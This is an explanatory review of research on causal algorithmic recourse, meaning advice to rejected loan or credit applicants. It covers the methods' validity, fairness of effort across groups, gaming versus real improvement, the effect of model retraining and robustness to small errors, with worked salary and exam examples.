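The subpopulation method averages an action's outcome over people who match the individual on the features the action can't affect, without assuming a form for the equations. Karimi and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate this average from ordinary records.

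In the salary example, people who earn $85,000 have average savings of $25,500, for a total of only $212,500. Without a safety margin, the method would therefore recommend that the woman aim for a salary of $90,000, because the average leaves out the extra $2,500 she saves. That is a raise of $15,000, when $10,000 would be enough. The same advice would fail someone who saves $2,500 less than average for her salary, because her total at $90,000 would also be $212,500.

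Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated loan model with seven variables: age, gender, education, loan amount, repayment period, income and savings. Because they had written the true equations, they could check each recommendation against them. Validity is the share of recommended actions that lead to loan approval when carried out. Cost is the size of the change as a percentage of each feature's range.

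| Method | Validity, linear classifier | Validity, neural network | Validity, random forest | Cost, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subpopulation | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The 19% figure, the most striking in the paper, comes from the least favourable of three classifiers. The linear method's actions also cost almost as much as the ideal ones, which suggests that many of them fell just short. A method that chooses actions that land exactly on the approval boundary will miss it whenever its equations are slightly off in the wrong direction. The fitted curves also had no safety margin, but the Gaussian process did, so some of its advantage probably comes from that margin and not from a better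 model of the applicants.

The subpopulation method requires larger changes because it has to work for a whole group. Even a version that used the true equations to compute the group average reached only 93% with the linear classifier, since some people differ from their group. In a smaller simulation with non-additive noise, it reached 100%, against 95% for the Gaussian process.

### Hidden causes and uncertain graphs

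Both methods still assume causal sufficiency and a known graph. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency for features that take only a few values.

Suppose salary and savings are each either low or high. Whatever the hidden causes are, a person's savings can respond to salary in only four ways: always low, always high, the same as salary, or the opposite of salary. How common each type is remains unknown, but the records limit the possibilities. The method computes the lowest and highest expected scores consistent with those records. If even the lowest is above 0.5, the action succeeds on average.

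These bounds can be too wide to help. If someone with a low salary and low savings got a raise, her savings would either rise too or stay low. If hidden causes may take any form, other people's records don't show which is more likely. The raise is then certain to get her the loan only if the lender would approve her at the higher salary even with low savings. Knowing which pairs of features share a hidden cause can narrow the bounds.

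The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no feature with three yes-or-no causes has 256 response types, and one with five has more than four billion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues reported only preliminary experiments, in which some actions had a lower bound above 0.5.

The graph may be uncertain even when there are no hidden causes, because several graphs can fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026), which Karimi co-wrote, gives the example of a mortgage applicant. The data can't show whether her savings reduce her debt or her debt prevents her from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either, with slightly more effort.

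Their method looks for a single action that succeeds under every graph that fits the data, or under a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 rejected loan applicants, requiring success under every graph produced 341 recommendations, of which 251 worked. Lowering the requirement to 80% of the graphs produced 436 recommendations, of which 184 worked. Fewer worked because an action could fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph might be among them.

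All 436 of those actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. Passing in a fitted causal model is therefore weak evidence that an action will work, which is also a reason to be cautious about the German credit results.

### When circumstances change before the second application

A raise takes time. By the time the woman reapplies, her rent may have gone up and her $2,500 surplus may have shrunk, even if the bank keeps the same rule. Plečko and colleagues built their framework around this problem, which they illustrate with a student resitting an exam. Her score is:

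score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student attends and 0 if not. The other three are background variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. One student skipped office hours, scored 0 and failed. Her structural counterfactual keeps the background variables fixed, so with office hours she would have scored 1 and passed.

At the resit, however, only her ability is the same, while her stress and sleep are new draws. Given her first score, her second is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 10/3, so her chance of passing is one half. The university sees only her score. If it also knew that her ability was 1, the equation would give about 92% (the paper prints 76% because it drops the 2 in front of ability).

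Plečko and colleagues therefore divide each background variable into a fixed part and a part that may change. Their condition of post-recourse stability requires the background variables of features that the action can't affect to stay the same. For the affected features, the fixed part must stay the same and the changing part must follow the same distribution as before.

If both hold, old records remain a good guide to the population. If every student resat after attending office hours, their scores would have the same distribution as the first-attempt scores of students who attended. The condition fails if students arrive at the resit more stressed and less rested. In one version of the example, this lowers the average score after office hours from 1 to −1.

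Stability alone doesn't determine how a person's result after the action relates to her result before it. To describe that relation, the method compares her rank, among people with the same causes, before and after the action. Kendall's τ measures how closely the two ranks agree. At τ = 1 she keeps her rank, and at τ = 0 her old rank carries no information about her new one. An analyst can't determine τ from ordinary records, because they contain each person only once, and can only try several values to see how much the answer changes.

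A lender who keeps records of the same people before and after they act can estimate τ. She can also test whether Frank's copula, the formula that links the two ranks, fits the data. If it doesn't, she can predict each new value directly from the person's old value and the old and new values of its causes. For linear models, Plečko and colleagues proved that with enough data this reduces the expected squared error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's old and new noise.

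They tried the first approach on 10,459 real applications for home equity credit, using an assumed graph. As expected, lower values of τ gave a wider spread of predicted outcomes. They had no real before-and-after records, so they simulated them. With 500 simulated pairs at a time, the test usually detected that the copula was wrong in a dataset where everyone's rank rose after they acted. There, direct prediction came closer to the truth than the copula method or a method that ignored people's earlier values. Nobody has yet shown how stable real borrowers' circumstances are.

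Plečko and colleagues describe the 2020 paper as a special case in which the background variables don't change. This is true of its Gaussian-process method, but its subpopulation method in effect redraws the background variables of every affected feature, which corresponds to τ = 0. Karimi and colleagues had recommended the individual calculation when the background variables mostly describe the person, and the subpopulation calculation when those variables include surroundings that may change between applications. They said one model could use both, for different features.

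The 2026 framework adds the intermediate case, in which a single background variable partly persists, and a way to measure how much. For the woman seeking a loan, the fixed-background calculation gives a raise of $10,000 and the subpopulation average gives $15,000. If the correlation between her surplus now and her surplus when she reapplies were 0.5, she could expect to keep $1,250 of the $2,500, and a raise of $12,500 would give her an even chance.

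## Equal effort, real improvement and lasting validity in recourse

The recourse methods described so far search for the easiest action that reverses a decision. A woman who follows such advice to get a loan might have to work much harder for it than a similar man. The action might also raise her score without making her more likely to repay, or the lender might retrain its model before she reapplies, so that the action is no longer enough.

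### Equal decisions, unequal effort

A lender can treat two groups equally in every decision and still demand more effort from one, as von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues showed in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2022). In their example, two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The lender approves a credit card for everyone with an above-average income, and these are exactly the people who should get one. Half of each group is approved and there are no mistakes, so demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all hold. But if the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, rejected people are on average $8,000 short in one group and $16,000 short in the other.

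Let r(v) be the cost of the cheapest intervention that would get person v approved. The paper defines two kinds of unfairness:

group gap = |average r(v) of rejected people with A = 0 − average r(v) of rejected people with A = 1|

individual gap = the largest |r(v) − r(v′)| for any person v

Here v′ is the person's "counterfactual twin", her structural counterfactual in the other group. In 2019 Gupta and colleagues proposed a group criterion based on distance to the approval boundary, but that distance ignores an action's side effects on other features.

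Counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision in another group, implies neither criterion. In the credit card example, let a person's income relative to the average be U in one group and 2U in the other. Switching groups never moves anyone across the average, so the lender is counterfactually fair. But a woman who is $10,000 short in the second group would have been only $5,000 short in the first. The example depends on the lender's decision being a yes or no. If the chance of approval rose smoothly with income, switching groups would change that chance, and the lender would usually fail counterfactual fairness.

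Equal group averages don't guarantee fairness to individuals either. Suppose a coin flip decides who qualifies in each group, but each person would have had the opposite result if their protected attribute were different. The group averages match, even though every individual result depends on that attribute.

### Making costs equal

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that a lender can close the individual gap by using only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence, provided that a person and her twin can take the same actions with the same effort. The lender can also add the background variables of the remaining features, much as Kusner and colleagues used residuals.

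They tested both approaches on three simulated datasets with three features each. The table gives the range of results when a linear rule generated the true outcomes.

| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|
| All features and the protected attribute | 87–90% | 1.63–2.32 |
| All of these, trained with Gupta and colleagues' method | 66–68% | 0.78–1.50 |
| Only features the attribute doesn't influence | 65–67% | 0 |
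| Those features plus the true background variables | 87–90% | 0 |

The last row is a best case, because the researchers had written the equations and knew the background variables. A real lender would have to infer them using untestable assumptions.

This approach also leaves applicants with fewer ways to get approved. Nobody can change a background variable, so only one of the three features could still help. If gender influences income and a bank replaces income with its background variable, a pay rise no longer improves a woman's chances. She and her twin would need the same effort to get approved, but that effort might be large.

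The assumption of equal actions and costs can also fail, for example if law or custom keeps one group out of certain jobs. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) developed a version of causal recourse in which applicants first mark the features they can't change and may rank the others by difficulty. Excluding features made valid recommendations considerably harder to find and revealed differences in cost between social groups that didn't appear when everyone had the same list of changeable features.

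### The 92-hour week

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried their measures on the Adult dataset, which has records of about 45,000 people and is commonly used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They borrowed a causal graph from earlier papers and trained a classifier that did not use sex, age or nationality. They took ten rejected people from each of the eight groups defined by these three attributes, and compared each of the 80 with seven counterfactual twins. The cost of recourse differed between a person and their twins by 24.32 on average and by 61.53 at most.

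The largest gap involved an older woman from outside the US who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost option was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. For her twin who was an older American man, it was to go to professional school and work in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5. Five of the eight versions of this person were told to work 92 hours a week, which is more than 13 hours every day.

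These costs are poor measures of effort. The woman's cost of 67 is just the 67 extra hours, and one more level of education counts about as much as one more hour of work a week. If the scale had given professional school a much higher value, the gap might have shrunk or reversed. The study does show that a classifier can lead to very different advice for different groups even if it never uses the protected attributes, but it provides little evidence about how much harder one group would have to work.

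### Changing incomes instead of the classifier

In the credit card example, the only classifiers that equalise the cost of recourse approve everybody or nobody. The spread of incomes causes the gap, so von Kügelgen and colleagues considered using a subsidy to change them.

In dollars, their main version gives $15,000 to everyone in the more spread-out group who is more than $15,000 short. Nobody crosses the approval line, so the lender's decisions stay the same. The average shortfall in that group falls from about $16,000 to about $9,200, which reduces the gap between the groups from $8,000 to about $1,200. The payments cost about $3,400 per member of the group.

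One argument for such policies is that a subsidy spreads the cost more widely than a constraint on the classifier. The constraint puts the cost on the lender, who may have to approve people it would otherwise reject. A causal model helps because it can predict how a policy would affect incomes and everything that depends on them.

The example also shows that a policy can improve a group average while creating new unfairness within the group. Someone who was $16,000 short ends up $1,000 short, while someone who was $14,000 short gets no subsidy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues present the subsidy as a toy example and leave the design of real policies to future work.

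### Acceptance without improvement

Opening dummy credit card accounts can raise an applicant's credit score without making her more likely to repay a loan. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of gaming. Causal recourse would recommend the dummy accounts if they were the easiest way to get approved, because its causal model includes how features affect one another but not how they affect repayment.

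König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish acceptance, a favourable prediction Ŷ, from improvement, a favourable outcome Y in the real world. In their example, a hospital uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops may get a visitor in, but he is as infectious as before. Their method adds Y to the causal model and solves:

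minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

If every action takes some effort, the solution includes only actions on causes of Y. In the hospital example, it could include a vaccination but not cough drops.

The person still has to be accepted, of course. Suppose the lender's scores are accurate for people who have acted, so that their average score is γ, and the lender approves scores above t. A score can't exceed 1 if she is approved or t if she is rejected. If η is her chance of approval, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives:

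η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, she has at least a 90% chance of approval.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, assuming correct causal knowledge. In the three datasets where gaming was possible, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no real improvement. When the task was to predict programming skill, both recommended only changes to an applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more work experience. Its advice took more effort but was much more likely to work with other equally accurate models trained on the same data.

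Applicants might reasonably prefer the easier advice. König and colleagues answer that a lender who promises to honour it is committing to make mistakes, and that without such a promise applicants may make the effort and still be rejected. The argument is good when the lender is predicting something it has a right to care about. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified against a predictor with a morally questionable purpose. Advice on self-improvement also doesn't give someone turned away because of a spurious association with her country of origin the grounds she needs to contest the decision.

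### When advice changes the model

Lenders retrain their models on new data, which will include people who followed earlier recommendations. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call recourse performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted after they followed its recommendations. They proved that, without hidden common causes, recourse can fail this test only if it recommends changing an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, or if effects of the outcome influence who gets which recommendation.

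The first problem arises in an example about a psychiatric hospital that decides whether a patient may spend a day outside. Let Y be how safe the patient is that day, C a long-term score and E the result of a quick examination:

Y := C + U₁

E := Y + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are independent and have the same normal distribution around zero, and the hospital wants to approve patients whose Y is at least 0. Its best estimate of Y is (C + E)/2, so it approves anyone with C + E ≥ 0. A patient with C = −1 can get approved by giving answers that bring E up to 1, but this doesn't make him safer. Once enough patients do this, a good examination result predicts Y less well, and the retrained model again rejects patients with C below 0.

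The second problem can arise even when people really improve. Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified. The employer rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and recommends that they get a degree.

The degree helps, but only about 18% of these people become qualified, because their lack of GitHub activity signaled that they were less able to work on their own. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, only 43% of the degree holders in it are qualified. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

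König and colleagues wrote in 2022 that any accurate classifier would accept people who followed improvement-focused recourse. The 2025 result shows that this requires further conditions. Recourse that acts only on causes remains valid if the relevant background variables take fresh values before the second application. It also remains valid if those variables stay the same and a person's features carry the same information about the variables before and after she acts. Linear equations with additive noise meet this second condition.

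They also ran experiments with five kinds of simulated equations and a model of college admissions fitted to real data. In the admissions model, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse by nearly 80%. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made it easier to change effects than causes, so the experiments show how badly recourse can fail when gaming is easy, but they don't measure how often gaming is easy in practice. They advise lenders against relying on standard counterfactual explanations or causal recourse.

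Avasarala and colleagues try to solve the problem from the lender's side, by looking for a model that stays the same after people respond to it and the lender retrains. With a linear score and quadratic costs, they proved that repeated retraining approaches such a model if:

κ < γ / (βΛ)

κ measures how strongly people respond, and Λ is larger when actions take little effort or have large effects on other features and the outcome. The constants γ and β describe the shape of the lender's error function, and this γ is unrelated to the probability target above.

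They tested this on the simulated loan model of Karimi and colleagues and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Full retraining never converged on the loan model when κ was 5, 10 or 15, but it converged within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data at every value tried. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, a bound far too low to be much use as a guide. Models that accounted for people's responses predicted better than ordinary ones, and the advantage grew with κ.

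The framework assumes a known causal model. Its formula for the best action doesn't depend on the applicant's features, so every applicant gets the same advice. The experiments measure prediction error and which features change, but not how many people get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

### The cheapest action is fragile

Even if the lender never changes its model, advice that requires little effort can fail because of a tiny error in the applicant's data. The woman in the salary example needed a total of $225,000, and a $10,000 raise brought her to exactly that. If her savings had been $24,999 instead of $25,000, she would have ended up $5 short.

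Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that an arbitrarily small error can undo the recourse action that requires the least effort. They made three common assumptions: larger changes require more effort, anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller version of it, and noise is additive. Under these assumptions, the least-effort action ends exactly on the approval boundary, with no margin for error, because if it went past the boundary, a slightly smaller change would also work.

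On five datasets, they found that errors of a millionth to a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough. For age in the Adult dataset, a hundredth of a standard deviation is about seven weeks.

In a linear model, the remedy is to aim for a higher threshold. The model multiplies the woman's savings by five, so to guard against an error of up to $1,000 in them, she should raise her target by $5,000, to $230,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her total, so she needs a raise of $12,000 instead of $10,000.

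This puts the whole burden of uncertainty on the applicant, and for some people no robust action exists. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suggested training classifiers to rely more on features that people can change and to behave more like linear models. This generally allowed many more people to find robust recourse. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and not at all on three of the five datasets. But features that are easy to change may also be easy to game, so a lender using this approach would need to check that those features are causes of repayment.

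### Influence and practical use

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still build on causal recourse, often to show its shortcomings. König and colleagues use it as a baseline that fails after the model is retrained, and Budde, Valera and colleagues add personal limits to its optimisation problem. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that fair recourse is harder to achieve under causal constraints, because different groups may have different actions available. Plečko and colleagues object that some causal methods require a complete structural causal model, which is too demanding for most practical applications.

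Much less has happened outside research. A 2021 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, was meant to encourage practical adoption and included a panel on what successful deployment would require. *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, later reviewed 127 publications and found that they left the real-world setting of recourse "largely uncharted".

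None of the studies discussed here reports a deployed system that uses causal recourse, or a trial in which real applicants followed its advice. Researchers have asked online volunteers about recommendations for a car loan, but their answers can't show whether people would carry out the recommendations or what would happen if they did. A trial would have to follow rejected applicants long enough to see whether they acted on the advice, got the loan and repaid it.
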